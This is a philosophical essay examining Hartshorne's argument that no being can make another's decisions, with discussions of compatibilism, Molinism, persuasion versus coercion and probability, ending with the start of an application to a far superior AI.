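Hartshorne also thought that compatibilists use "character" in two senses. In the first, it means what Peter is like now, as he chooses. His choosing is then part of his character, so it is trivial to say that his character determines his choice. In the second, it means what he had become by the time he sat down. That character is "now a mere fact", almost like the past character of someone else. It influences him, but he still has to respond to it, and he may even begin to change it.

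The appeal to the fertilised egg is powerful, because nobody chooses to be a particular egg, but it proves less than Hartshorne thought. Unlike an egg, Peter can compare fish with chicken. A compatibilist will say that he acquired this ability gradually, as he learned to speak, and that it is his even though he did not create it. Nor is a man's relation to his own past character much like his relation to someone else's. If Peter promised last week to take Joan out, he has a reason to go that a stranger doesn't have.

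Hartshorne answered the charge of luck by saying that chance is what a decision looks like from the outside. An observer can see only that the past did not fix the result. Hartshorne thought that we seem to experience deciding as something more positive. He was right about the experience, but a compatibilist can describe it equally well, since Peter would feel himself weighing the fish against the chicken whether or not the result was already certain. Hartshorne can't tell us why Peter chose the fish when everything about him also allowed him to choose the chicken. He would have said that if an explanation left Peter no alternative, Peter would not have made a decision.

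Compatibilism is harder to accept when the cause is a person with a plan. Most people are not much troubled that their parents and genes made them fond of fish. They would be more troubled to learn that someone had designed all their thoughts to make them order a particular dish on a particular evening. The God of Bañez is more like that designer than like a set of genes. A committed compatibilist can reply that the designer would share the blame if Peter did something terrible, but that Peter's reasons are just as much his own in either case. This reply is consistent, though many people who accept ordinary compatibilism will hesitate to accept it.

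### If the compatibilists are right

If compatibilism is true, Hartshorne's argument can't show that a God who decides everything is impossible. Suppose that to decide is to act on one's own reasons. God could then settle every detail of Peter's evening, and Peter could also decide what to eat. Premise 3 would be false, because God and Peter would both have made the same decision. A God like Calvin's could make every decision without having a monopoly of power, since other agents would make decisions too.

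Hartshorne could keep premise 3 by insisting on his own definition of deciding, under which only the agent who settles what was open counts as deciding. But then he would need another reason to believe premise 2. The claim that people decide things is plausible because they obviously deliberate and choose. If they could do all that after God had settled the result, their deliberating would not be evidence that they settle anything themselves. Hartshorne would have to rely on his theory that every event completes itself in a way its past leaves open, and a compatibilist need not accept that theory.

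The weaker version of the argument, which assumes that people have libertarian freedom, would survive. But a compatibilist would see no reason to grant that assumption, since people could be responsible for what they do without that kind of freedom.

Hartshorne's moral complaint would also still apply, and would perhaps be stronger. A God who settled every act would have settled every murder, and could have given each murderer reasons not to kill. The murderers would still be guilty, since they acted on their own reasons. But God could not claim merely to have permitted the murders, and could not argue that freedom required the risk, because on this view God could have made a world in which everyone freely behaved well.

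## Can anyone decide how separate decisions combine?

Suppose two cars collide at a junction because one driver decided to turn and the other decided to overtake. Usually, neither driver decided that there would be a collision. In 1984 Hartshorne based a second argument against omnipotence on cases like this, in which the outcome depends on more than one agent.

If agent X decides to do A, agent Y independently decides to do B, and both succeed, the result is the combination AB. Neither agent decided AB, because each decided only one part of it. Hartshorne argued that God could not have decided it either, unless "decide" stands for an illusion when applied to God or to creatures. The past did not determine AB, because it did not determine A or B. Hartshorne called such a result chance and concluded that every world with several agents contains some chance. The Stoics and the classical theists,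 by contrast, had treated "chance" as a word for our ignorance of God's ways.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the argument with God as X. A is God's love for a certain woman, and B is her free acceptance of it. If God decided the combination of A and B, God must also have decided B, because B is part of it. But then it is hard to see in what sense her acceptance was free.

So far this only applies premise 3 to a pair of decisions, and anyone who thinks that God and a creature can both make the same decision will reject it for the same reason as before. The new claim is about results. A believer might grant that people make their own decisions and still trust that God decides how everything turns out. Hartshorne replies that how things turn out depends on how the decisions combine, which nobody decides.

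This is too quick, because someone else may have arranged what neither agent intended. In the sixth century, the philosopher Boethius described a farmer who digs in his field and finds gold that another man buried there. Neither man intended this, but Boethius thought that providence had brought their separate purposes together. Similarly, a hostess may seat two strangers side by side because she expects them to like each other. If they leave as friends, it is no accident, even though she made neither guest's decisions. Hartshorne's argument shows that she can't decide for them to become friends, but it doesn't show how reliably she could arrange it.

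### It takes two to make a contract

Griffin gave the name "omnipotence fallacy" to the assumption that an omnipotent being could bring about, all alone, anything that is logically possible. The Basinger brothers set out his example in *Divine Omnipotence*:

1. An omnipotent being can bring about any logically possible state of affairs alone.
2. A world of many actual beings without genuine evil is logically possible.
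3. So an omnipotent being could bring about such a world alone.

Genuine evil here means anything that makes the universe worse, all things considered, than it would have been otherwise. Griffin thought that this reasoning relied on an unstated assumption, Premise X, that other beings could completely determine a being's condition.

Contracts show what is wrong with the first step. Two people can agree to a lease, but neither can make the agreement alone. If Joan forges Peter's signature, the lease has two signatures but there is still no agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the covenants in Jewish scripture are similar, at least where they include human obligations as well as God's promises. God can offer a covenant and be relied on to keep it, but cannot also be the one who accepts it.

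A classical theist can agree with all of this. In *Reply to the Basingers on Divine Omnipotence*, Plantinga (1981) "enthusiastically" rejected the view that God can cause every possible state of affairs. His example was Eve's freely taking the apple, which is possible but God cannot cause. He found a similar exception in Aquinas, who held that God cannot make a woman a virgin once she has lost her virginity, although being a virgin is a possible condition.

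Griffin nevertheless accused Plantinga of committing the omnipotence fallacy. The Basinger brothers replied that Plantinga accepts the conclusion in step 3 but not the reasoning. He thinks God could have made a world without evil by making one in which nothing besides God determines itself. Griffin denied that there could be such a world, so he and Plantinga were disagreeing about premise 2. Both rejected Leibniz's view that God could create any possible world.

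The contract example is convincing, but it shows only that nobody can make an agreement alone, not that nobody can be sure of getting one. A man selling water in a desert can't decide for his customers that they will buy it, but he can be fairly sure they will.

### Asking at the right time

Hartshorne's argument depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose Peter is choosing between fish and steak, and Joan between white wine and red. If they write down their orders without consulting each other, neither chooses the combination, and they may well end up with steak and white wine.

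Now suppose Joan hears Peter order the fish before she chooses the wine. Only two combinations are left, and she picks one of them. She hasn't decided that Peter will have fish, but it isn't luck that the wine goes with it.

Joan can do something similar even if she orders first, as long as she can predict how Peter will respond. If she knows that he always chooses food to suit the wine, she can order white wine to get him to have the fish. She can choose between two of the four combinations, white wine with fish and red wine with steak. However well she predicts him, she can't get red wine with fish, because whenever she orders red he has steak.

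People are seldom so predictable. Suppose Joan wants Peter to agree to spend Christmas with her parents. She knows from experience that he agrees to this sort of thing 90% of the time if she asks in the morning, but only 20% in the evening, when he is tired. So she asks in the morning. If she had tossed a coin to choose the time, her chance of success would have been 55%. She raised it to 90% by controlling only when she asked.

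Peter still makes his own decision, and Joan can't raise his chance of agreeing above 90% on any one attempt. If she secretly wanted a refusal, she would do best to ask in the evening, when he would say no 80% of the time. But she may be able to ask more than once. If each morning's decision were unaffected by the earlier ones, the chance that he would agree at least once would be 99% over two mornings and 99.9% over three. A real husband would notice what she was doing, so the true figures would be lower. Even so, Joan can make the result she wants more likely while leaving the decision to Peter.

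Hartshorne partly allowed for this. He wrote that X and Y may harmonise through "good management and good luck", and that it is as wrong to attribute everything to one as to the other. He also gave God's management a large role, since he thought God sets the laws of nature, which limit freedom and chance. But by his definition Peter's agreement at breakfast is still partly chance, because no single agent decided both that Joan would ask and that Peter would say yes. "Chance" is a misleading word for something that Joan planned and had good reason to expect. His argument shows that such results always include some luck, but the amount could be very small.

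Hartshorne could add that Joan has determined only the outline of what happens. Peter says yes, but she doesn't determine how warmly he says it or what he privately thinks of her father. That is true, but these details would hardly matter to Joan, who only wanted to know where they would be at Christmas.

### Molina's God

Joan can only estimate how likely Peter is to give a particular answer. The sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows exactly what Peter would freely say if Joan asked him at breakfast this Tuesday, and what he would say if she asked on Wednesday, if it were raining, or if he had married someone else.

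Molina called this middle knowledge because he placed it between two kinds of knowledge that theologians already attributed to God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* explains the three as follows. By natural knowledge God knows whatever is necessarily true, such as that one and one make two, and everything that could possibly happen. By free knowledge God knows what is true because of God's own decision about what to create. What Peter would freely say on Tuesday fits neither description. It isn't a necessary truth, because he could give the other answer, but God did not decide it either. Molina thought that God knew countless truths of this kind before deciding to create anything. ("Before" refers to the order of explanation, because Molina did not think that God learned things over time.)

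Ordinary foreknowledge would be much less useful than middle knowledge. If God knew only that Joan will ask on Tuesday and that Peter will refuse, it would be too late to choose a better day. Middle knowledge also covers situations that never arise, so God can compare them all and create the one in which Peter says yes.

Plantinga and later followers of Molina therefore distinguish two ways God might bring something about. God might cause it directly (strong actualization), or might put a free person in circumstances in which God knows she will freely do it (weak actualization). The philosopher Dean Zimmerman, an opponent of Molinism, discusses what some Christians take to be a real case. In Luke's gospel, Jesus sends his disciples to fetch a donkey and tells them to answer any objection with "The Lord has need of it." They do, and the owner lets the donkey go. If Jesus knew these words would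 work, he arranged the owner's decision without making it for him.

This kind of arranging threatens Hartshorne's second argument much more than Joan's does. Molina's God can choose A knowing exactly which B will follow, and so can choose the combination AB, even though Y alone makes decision B. The world contains many beings, they all decide things, and nobody makes anyone else's decision, so the three premises of Hartshorne's first argument could all be true even though God takes no risk.

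### Why even this God cannot get everything

Joan had no way of getting red wine with fish. Molina's God has the same problem on a larger scale, as Plantinga's reasoning shows when we apply it to Peter:

1. Suppose that if Joan asked Peter at breakfast on Tuesday, in exactly specified circumstances, he would freely refuse.
2. Since he would be free, he could agree. So there is a possible world in which she asks him in those very circumstances and he freely agrees.
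3. To get that world, God would have to arrange the circumstances and leave the answer to Peter. But then Peter would refuse.
4. If God caused Peter to agree instead, he wouldn't be agreeing freely.
5. So this is a possible world that God cannot bring about.

If Peter would freely agree on Tuesday, the same reasoning shows that God cannot bring about the world in which Peter freely refuses. Whichever Peter would do, there is a possible world that God cannot bring about, and the same is true of every free choice anyone might face.

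Usually God could get round this by choosing another day. But suppose that Peter would refuse in every situation in which he was free to answer, even if he had just won the lottery or Joan was in tears. Then God could make him say yes, or could create somebody more obliging for Joan to marry, but could not get Peter to agree freely to this Christmas. Nor could God change this about Peter, because on Molina's view God has no say in what people would freely do. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, compares these truths to a hand of cards that God was dealt "by no one in particular".

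Plantinga used this limit to answer the argument from evil. He held that for any free person there is a possible world in which that person always does right. But he argued that God might have been unable to bring about any world in which every free creature always does right, because of what the creatures would have done. Plantinga knew of no reason to think this was true, but he only needed to show that it was possible, because he was answering the charge that God's existence and evil contradict each other.

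*A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* argues that if standard Molinism is true, there are two morally perfect worlds such that God could always bring about at least one of them. If so, there could not have been a situation in which every world available to God contained wrongdoing. This would threaten Plantinga's reply to the argument from evil, but God would still be unable to bring about every possible free act.

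When Bergmann says that God has "full providential control", he means that God can bring about any free act that somebody would perform in some circumstances, and that no other free acts ever happen. He does not mean that God can bring about every possible free act.

The facts about what people would freely do might also suit God extremely well. Zimmerman argues that Molinists must allow for a world in which God could get any possible person to do anything open to that person, by means that seem to have nothing to do with the choice. For example, God might get a woman to accept a job by arranging specks of dust one way before the Big Bang, and to refuse it by arranging them another way. Zimmerman finds it incredible that people in such a world would be free.

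Bergmann replies that a circumstance matters to a choice only if it is part of the person's mental state or can affect it, so a Molinist can dismiss the dust. This deals with the strangest part of the example, but God might have the same complete control through things that do matter to people, such as what they remember or who is in the room. Zimmerman is tempted to say that freedom by definition excludes being under someone else's complete control, but he admits, "I do not see how to prove this." Hartshorne would need to prove something like it to show that arranging circumstances can never amount to full control.

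### Are there such truths to know?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Whitehead nor Hartshorne discussed Molina's theory, but process philosophers have three replies to it.

They first complain that the truths God is supposed to know have no explanation. Suppose it is true that Peter would freely agree if Joan asked him on Tuesday, though he could refuse. God did not make this true, and if Joan never asks, Peter never does anything to make it true either. Adams (1991) argues that when one thing would follow from another, this is usually because the first logically or causally necessitates the second. If Joan had dropped the glass, for example, it would have broken, because glass is brittle and the floor is hard. But if Peter's circumstances necessitated his answer, he would not be free in the libertarian sense.

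One Molinist answer is that such truths are simply facts about Peter and need no further ground. Craig (2001) argues in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the "Grounding Objection"* that it is far from evident that they need anything to make them true. Others point out that statements about the future seem to be in the same position. It may be true today that Peter will order fish next Friday, although nothing that exists today makes it true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that if we accept this, we have no reason to object to truths about what he would order in a situation that never arises.

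A Molinist could reply that Hartshorne could not fully explain Peter's choice of the fish either. If Hartshorne can accept an unexplained choice, perhaps Molina can accept an unexplained truth. But the two aren't quite alike. Peter's ordering fish is something he actually does, but there is no such event when it is true that he would have ordered fish at a restaurant nobody ever built, and nothing in his character guarantees that he would have. Joan's percentages avoid this difficulty, because Peter's habits and his tiredness in the evening can make it true that he would probably agree. It is much harder to say what could make it true that he definitely would.

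Another reply concerns people who don't exist yet. We can sensibly ask what Peter would do because he has a character and a history. But God is supposed to have known what Peter would do before deciding whether to create him, and to have known the same about people God never created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newborn called Kim, who may one day have a first child called Chris. We can say for certain only that half of Chris's chromosomes will come from Kim. What Chris would do in a given situation depends on many decisions that nobody has made yet.

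Molinists can answer that God has a complete idea of each possible person, including how that person would choose. This may explain where God finds the information, but not why the idea of Chris includes one free choice rather than the other. If God put the choice into the idea, God decided it, and if Chris did, someone who has never existed has already decided something. The Molinist has to say that the choice is simply part of the idea, so the second reply leads back to the first.

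The last of the three replies is that Molina's view does not preserve freedom. Suppose it is true that Oswald would shoot Kennedy in the exact circumstances he was in. Then God could not have created a world in which Oswald freely held his fire in those circumstances. Process philosophers infer that Oswald couldn't really have held his fire, and so wasn't free.

God could not bring about a world in which Oswald held his fire because Oswald would not have cooperated, but that doesn't show that Oswald was unable to cooperate. Similarly, Joan may be unable to get Peter to agree to spend Christmas with her parents even though he is able to agree. Bergmann, following the Molinist Thomas Flint, adds that if Oswald had held his fire, it would never have been true that he would shoot. On this view, Oswald had power over the truth that God relied on.

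Hasker (1999) attacks this claim in *A new anti-Molinist argument*. He argues that Molinists need people to be able to bring about the truths about what they would do, but that people can't, because the world's history already fixes these truths. In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the subject, John Laing illustrates a related objection with his own marriage. It was true that if he proposed to Stefana, she would accept. This would have been true even if he had never proposed, and she would then have done nothing to make it true. So it seems that her accepting didn't make it true either.

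Molinists reply that people can have a kind of power over the past. Stefana couldn't change what God had known, but if she were going to refuse, God would have known that instead. This reply is at least consistent, but it gives no power to people whom God decided not to create. Bergmann accepts that God may leave someone out because of what that person would freely have done, and that person never gets the chance to prove God wrong.

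The first of the three replies is the strongest. It shows that Molinists have to believe in a vast number of truths that nothing explains and that God had to accept as they were, though it doesn't reveal a contradiction in middle knowledge. Hartshorne would also have rejected the Molinists' comparison with truths about the future, because he didn't think there were any truths about what people will freely do.

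### "Will", "won't" and "may"

Hartshorne held that even God cannot know a decision that nobody has made yet. If Peter has not chosen his dinner for Friday, a God who "knew" that he would have fish would be mistaken.

The obvious objection comes from logic. In Aristotle's example, either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not. It seems that one of these must be true, and that a God who doesn't know which is ignorant of something. In 1939 Hartshorne defended the view, usually attributed to Aristotle, that the "either/or" statement is true although neither half is true or false yet. It is hard to see how this could be so, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he soon found a simpler solution.

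Hartshorne proposed that "there will be a battle" means that every possibility still open for tomorrow includes a battle, and "there will not be a battle" means that none of them does. If some do and some don't, both statements are false, and the truth is that there may or may not be a battle. This breaks no law of logic, because "will" and "will not" leave room for a third case, just as "everyone came" and "no one came" do. In his view, God knows how open tomorrow is. Hartshorne was pleased to find the same distinction in Dickens, where Scrooge asks the last ghost whether it is showing him things that will be or only things that may be.

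Hartshorne's account doesn't quite fit the way people talk. If Joan bets on Monday that Peter will order fish on Friday, and he does, we say she was right. On Hartshorne's account, what she said on Monday was false, because Peter could still have ordered something else. Hartshorne could answer that the bet was about how things would turn out, and that Joan deserves her winnings whether or not it was already true on Monday that Peter would order fish. The philosopher Patrick Todd defended a similar view in 2021, and also counts both "he will" and "he won't" as false when the matter is open. Todd's version doesn't require past causes to settle which statements about the future are true, though he doubts that anything else does.

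The same applies to claims about what people would do. If Joan asked on Tuesday, Peter might agree and might refuse, so it would be false that he would agree and also false that he would refuse. God could know that Peter was 90% likely to agree, but there would be nothing more definite to know.

Molinists usually insist that one of the two must be true. An example from the philosopher David Lewis suggests otherwise. If the composers Verdi and Bizet had come from the same country, Bizet might have been Italian or Verdi might have been French, and neither answer seems better than the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the Molinists' reply that Lewis's case leaves open which of two men would be different, whereas the proposal leaves open only Stefana's answer, and she must either accept or not. But she has to do one or the other only if John proposes, and it doesn't follow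 that there is already a truth about which she would do.

Even if the future is open, God could still arrange a great deal. Bergmann points out that a God who could not know free decisions in advance would still know everyone's motives, weaknesses and history, and so could steer people much as parents steer their children or con artists their victims, only far better. Such a God would certainly know to ask Peter in the morning. How much a being could achieve this way, especially with large groups, depends on how predictable people are, which Hartshorne's argument does not establish.

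X cannot make Y's decision, and so cannot make both decisions in AB, whether or not the future is open. This follows from premise 3, which Molina accepted for free people. On his view, God arranges Peter's circumstances, and Peter decides. But Hartshorne also wrote that "risk is inherent in life itself", and that not even God could make it otherwise, which does require an open future. If there are truths about what everyone would freely do, God could have looked through them before creating anything and chosen a world with no surprises in it. God might not have found a world in which Peter went to his in-laws willingly, but God would have known that from the start.

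## How much could the greatest possible power still settle?

God could leave all of Peter's decisions to Peter and still settle a great deal about his life. Peter can't get home from the restaurant by flapping his arms, and he can't eat the same piece of fish twice. He had no say in these limits, but Hartshorne thought God did, because God sets the laws of nature.

Other agents always make some decisions of their own, so even a perfect being can't decide results in detail. It would still have an ideal ability to decide general outlines, which Hartshorne identified with natural laws. Creatures then work out the details within these laws.

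### Setting the laws

Hartshorne wrote in 1967 that the only acts of God we can identify are the laws of nature. On this view, God decided that water runs downhill but did not send any particular flood. Hartshorne argued that the laws must be either brute facts or the decisions of a cosmic mind. Many physicists would accept the laws as brute facts, but we can still ask how much such a mind could settle if there were one.

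A single law can settle a lot. Because no signal can travel faster than light, nobody on Earth will ever have a quick conversation with anyone near another star. Hartshorne was rather glad of this, since he thought people already had enough trouble coping with news from their own planet. The law limits how fast every message can travel, but does not determine its content.

Hartshorne thought that creatures could do nothing without some order that none of them had decided. Peter can order fish only because air carries sound in a regular way. Hartshorne therefore held that God guarantees certain limits, and he did not think his argument about freedom weakened this guarantee. "That not everything can be guaranteed does not mean that nothing can be," he wrote in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

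Hartshorne did not say how narrow the limits could be. Perhaps God could have made a world in which nobody's arm was strong enough to kill. People there would still make decisions, so Hartshorne's premises would all be true. He could answer that laws are general, and that an arm too weak to kill would also be too weak to chop wood. That is a reason for God not to choose such a law, but it doesn't show that God couldn't choose it.

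### "Irresistible grace"

Hartshorne's vocabulary makes it hard to tell how much power he was giving to God. In *That Hartshorne is really of two minds* (2005), Schubert Ogden, a theologian who had studied with Hartshorne at Chicago, pointed out that Hartshorne sometimes included power in his lists of God's necessary attributes and sometimes left it out. In one essay, Hartshorne named unsurpassable wisdom and goodness, and two pages later he named knowledge, power and goodness. Ogden took the two lists as evidence that Hartshorne was in two minds about "omnipotence".

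The evidence is slight, because the shorter list begins with "such attributes as" and may not have been meant to be complete. Hartshorne was certainly ambivalent about the word "omnipotence", though. He published a book that called omnipotence a mistake, but in 1990 he wrote that the book itself qualified the charge. He believed in omnipotence if it meant ideally great power over everything.

Hartshorne also wrote that God "decrees," "imposes" and even "enforces" natural laws, yet he held that everything God does to the world is persuasion. He tried to reconcile these claims by comparing natural laws with human ones. A government needs punishments because some people would otherwise break the law, but God needs none because God makes the patterns of nature attractive to the creatures that follow them. Hartshorne wrote that "God charms the creatures" and added, "If you like, this is irresistible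 grace."

Hartshorne borrowed the phrase "irresistible grace", which Calvinists use for help from God that people cannot refuse, to write about the laws of nature. He meant that creatures cannot help accepting the outline these laws set, but he still thought that creatures decide the detail.

Ogden concluded that Hartshorne considered coercion weaker than persuasion, a poor substitute used by people who can't move others in a better way. The process theologian John Cobb similarly said that using force on his own children expressed his "total powerlessness in all ways that matter". A president who needs a soldier in every polling station has less influence over voters than one they adore.

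Ogden's reading explains why Hartshorne could call God's influence both persuasive and unlimited, but "persuasion" is still not a natural word for what a law of nature does. A person can reject a persuasive speech but can't opt out of gravity. The philosopher Barry Whitney found a coercive side to God's power in process theism, since no creature can repeal a natural law. Process and Faith's *God & Power* (2011) accepts that God "strictly determines limits" and that God coerces extensively if that counts as coercion, but objects that this stretches the word too far. Under either description, creatures have no choice about the limits.

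### What creatures can receive

Hartshorne denied that God's influence has any limit of its own. He wrote that the limit is in creatures' "capacity to receive influence". A free being is the kind of thing that no one could control completely, so God's inability to do so is not a weakness.

Even the best possible piano teacher has pupils who must move their own fingers. If a pupil plays a wrong note, it doesn't follow that a better teacher could have prevented it, since no better teacher is possible. Hartshorne's distinction works in the same way, and it supports his claim that God has the greatest possible power. But it doesn't change how much God can settle, just as the note is equally wrong whether the limit lies in the teacher or in the pupil.

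God might also have some choice about how receptive creatures are. Hartshorne held that atoms have much less freedom than people, so God should be able to settle nearly everything an atom does. A God who cared mainly about control could have stopped at atoms, or tried to. Hasker similarly said that the God of process theism could have left the world simpler. So the limit on what God can settle about people depends partly on the existence of people, which God encouraged.

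### Two kinds of coercion

Process theists say that God persuades and never coerces. If they mean "coerce" in the strict sense, God could still have a great deal of control. In this sense, one being coerces another if it makes the other's decision for it. Griffin (1991), in *Why God Cannot Coerce*, drew the line between leaving the other being no self-determination, which is coercion, and leaving it some, which is persuasion. If the other being determines any part of what it does, however small, the influence on it was persuasive.

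By this definition, a robber who points a gun at a cashier is persuading her, because she could still scream, run or refuse. In this strict sense, nobody has ever coerced anybody. If God doesn't either, we still know almost nothing about how much God controls, since God might settle one per cent of what happens or all but a tiny fraction of it.

In the ordinary sense, people coerce each other all the time. Basinger (1986), in *Human Coercion*, gives the examples of parents who carry a stubborn child to bed and a government that allows its citizens no part in making the laws. Both restrict people's options against their will, although the child can still decide to kick. Oomen describes a woman pulling a man out of the path of a tram. He still has thousands of options, and may stumble or keep his balance, thank her or swear at her. But she has removed, without asking him, the possibility of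 his being killed under the tram.

Oomen contrasts this with a school counsellor whose pupil wants to drop out. The counsellor tells him about another course and shows him what is good about it. This gives him another option, but her plan works only if the course appeals to him. A God who can act only like the counsellor has much less control over particular events than one who can also act like the woman at the tram stop.

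### Why Hartshorne's God can't grab anyone's arm

Hartshorne was not a pacifist. In 1941 he wrote about the threat of Nazism, "Freedom must not be free to destroy freedom." He thought somebody would always use brute force, and that conscientious people should keep it as a last resort. But he believed only beings with a particular location could use such force.

His reason depends on a distinction between direct and indirect influence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. One moment of a person's experience acts directly on the next, as when she remembers what she has just heard. She acts on other people only indirectly, through her own body and whatever lies between them, as when she moves the air by speaking or pushes somebody. Brute force is always indirect. God acts directly on every individual and has no separate body to push with.

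Griffin added that strict coercion is possible when the thing being acted on makes no decisions as a whole. A cue can completely determine where a billiard ball goes because the ball, like a chess piece, is only a collection of molecules. A father who carries his daughter out of the room is treating her body as such a collection. Griffin thought that even the father's own mind has to persuade his arms to lift her, which becomes obvious when he is tired or drunk.

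Basinger argued that process theists had shown at most that strict coercion is impossible, and that the power they already give to God seems to be enough for ordinary coercion. If it isn't, a parent who puts a child to bed by force has a useful power that God lacks.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that God could persuade the child to go to bed, or persuade the parent to carry her there. This extends God's reach considerably, because God could persuade creatures with hands to pull an arm or lock a door. But God would then need someone suitable to be nearby and willing to help, and at an empty tram stop nobody would pull the man back.

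Oomen answers Basinger from Whitehead's philosophy instead. To coerce someone is to take possibilities away. Whitehead's God contains all possibilities, and Oomen thinks that such a being could not remove any of them, just as white light, which contains every colour, could not limit the colours that an object reflects. This God can only make some possibilities more attractive than others. Hartshorne could not easily borrow this answer, because his God, by setting the laws of nature, takes away possibilities such as sending a message faster than light.

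### A vote among a thousand people

Even if God can only persuade, God may still be able to settle a lot. Suppose 1,000 people are voting on whether to build a bridge, and a powerful being wants them to build it. The being can't cast anyone's vote and can only give each person a 60% chance of voting for the bridge. Suppose also that the votes are independent, so one person's vote doesn't affect how likely anyone else is to vote for the bridge.

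The being has almost no hope of a unanimous vote. The chance that two particular people both vote for the bridge is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. For ten people it is already down to 0.6%, and for all of them it is

0.6^1000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−222.

Written out as a decimal, this number has 221 zeros after the point before the first other digit.

A majority is a different matter. It needs at least 501 votes, so we add up the chances of getting exactly 501, exactly 502, and so on up to 1,000. If C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 1,000, the chance of a majority is

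the sum, from k = 501 to k = 1,000, of C(1000, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(1000−k) ≈ 1 − 1.0 × 10^−10.

That is above 99.9999999%. The being would expect to lose about one such vote in ten billion. On average it gets 600 votes, and the usual variation around that average (the standard deviation) is √(1000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15 votes. To lose, it would have to fall 100 votes short of the average, which is more than six times the usual variation.

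It doesn't take much influence to achieve this, as a comparison of different strengths shows:

| Chance that each person votes for the bridge | Chance of a majority | Chance of a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 49% | about 10^−301 |
| 55% | about 99.9% | about 2 × 10^−260 |
| 60% | above 99.9999999% | about 10^−222 |
| 99% | practically 100% | about 0.004% |
| 99.9% | practically 100% | about 37% |

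If every voter had been equally likely to vote either way, the being could have made one result nearly certain by shifting each voter's chances by only ten percentage points. Most of them might never have noticed so slight an influence.

These figures depend heavily on people voting independently. Suppose everyone copies the same neighbour, who has a 60% chance of voting for the bridge. Each person still has a 60% chance, but the chance of a majority is only 60%, and so is the chance of a unanimous vote. Or suppose that half the time, a rumour about the cost goes round the town. Each person has a 40% chance of voting for the bridge with the rumour and an 80% chance without it. The average is still 60%, but the being wins only about half the time. Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so a being that wanted to be sure of the result would also have to deal with whatever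 influences them all at once.

Hartshorne did not make this calculation, but it fits his view of natural law. A physicist can predict roughly how many atoms will decay but not which ones. Similarly, the being can be nearly certain of about 600 votes without knowing whose they will be, since that is still open.

"Outline" may understate the importance of this. If the new road to the bridge has to go through Peter's house, the majority has settled where he can live, whichever way he voted. So a being with no control over people's decisions could still have considerable control over their lives.

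### When one person is enough

The same arithmetic gives much worse odds when a single person can prevent the desired result. Suppose each of 1,000 people, independently, has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without killing anyone. The chance that nobody kills is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise it to 99%, the being would have to give each person about a 99.999% chance. This gives some support to Hartshorne's explanation of evil, because a God with enormous influence over everybody could keep most people from murder and still fail to prevent some murders.

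One person can also be enough for a good result. If ten people are at the tram stop, and God gives each of them a 60% chance of pulling the man back, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.4^10, or about 99.99%. This again assumes that their choices are independent, and in a real crowd people may hesitate because they expect somebody else to act. But a God who can only persuade could still prevent many accidents wherever there are plenty of helpers.

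Hartshorne thinks molecules make decisions too, so there are always plenty of helpers, which strengthens Basinger's objection. Air molecules move in all directions at around a thousand miles an hour, and a gale is only a comparatively small drift in one direction on top of that motion. If God could persuade each molecule near the tram stop to veer slightly the same way, the wind might push the man to safety. God would not have made any molecule's decision, let alone the man's, and would not have needed a body. Buchanan makes a similar suggestion in *Why Can’t God Do More?* when he asks why God could not align the atoms of objects to avert accidents and natural disasters.

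Hartshorne's best reply is that God has already persuaded the molecules to do something else. If they all suddenly moved one way without any physical cause, they would break the laws that God set, so Basinger is in effect asking God to break God's own laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is an important difference between God and the police, who can hold a man's arms without breaking any law of nature.

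This may be a good reason for God not to send the wind, but it doesn't show that God can't. Hartshorne seems to have half accepted this. In a letter to Basinger in August 1988, he doubted he had ever claimed that miracles never occur. He thought they probably didn't, because error or deceit is usually a likelier explanation of the reports. He also doubted that human beings were wise enough to judge how far the value of natural laws "justifies the absence of notable divine intervention". Basinger replied that he wasn't quite sure what a miracle could be in Hartshorne's philosophy. A wind of willing molecules is one possible answer, but it would be awkward for Griffin, who thought that God cannot exert even ordinary physical force.

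Hartshorne's argument doesn't rule out ordinary coercion by God. If God can coerce people in this way, God can prevent almost any particular act while leaving the person free to decide other things, much as on Pike's selective view. Even if God can't coerce people, God can still make such acts less likely for everyone at once.

### How strong could persuasion be?

All these results depend on how far God can raise the chance of a single decision. Process philosophers hold that every event begins with a feeling, which comes from God, of what would be best for it in the circumstances. Buchanan asks why God could not make this feeling stronger when much is at stake, and wonders how hard God was trying to persuade Hitler to shut down the SS. Griffin himself had allowed that God's persuasion might sometimes be "compulsive", meaning hard to ignore.

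Buchanan speculates about what might limit God's influence on creatures. Perhaps a moment of God's experience lasts much longer than a moment of ours, so God can't adjust each feeling in time. Or perhaps there are too many creatures for God to guide each one in detail at every moment. God might then offer only a general push towards kindness or beauty, and some evils would happen in the matters this left open. These speculations are hard to reconcile with Hartshorne's claim that no conceivable being could influence creatures better than God does.

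The theologian Thomas Jay Oord, whose work Buchanan was discussing, replied that God does the best possible at every moment to prevent evil. He wrote that a God who operated at "half-throttle" would be neither loving nor just. Hartshorne could say the same, but this reply leaves open how much God's best can achieve. The greatest possible influence might give a man a 60% chance of putting down his gun, or a 99.999% chance. Hartshorne's argument requires only that the man himself settle something about his decision.

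## Does the argument limit what a far superior AI could determine about people?

Hartshorne was writing about God, but he thought that no being could make another's decision. If he was right, parents, governments and hypnotists can't do this, and neither could an AI far more capable than any human.

Process philosophers discuss AI. For example, the Center for Process Studies lists a conversation in which Darren Iammarino discusses AI and process metaphysics. But there seems to be no published work that applies the argument against omnipotence to an AI. Any conclusion about AI here is therefore an inference from Hartshorne's premises, and he might not have accepted every part of it.

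### Which premises carry over?

Premise 1, that there are many actual beings, is much easier to defend for an AI than for God. Classical theists can say that God might have existed alone and made every decision. No AI could have started out alone, because people must exist before they can build it.

Premise 2, that every actual being decides something, is broader than necessary here. For the argument to limit what an AI could determine about people, it is enough that people have libertarian freedom.

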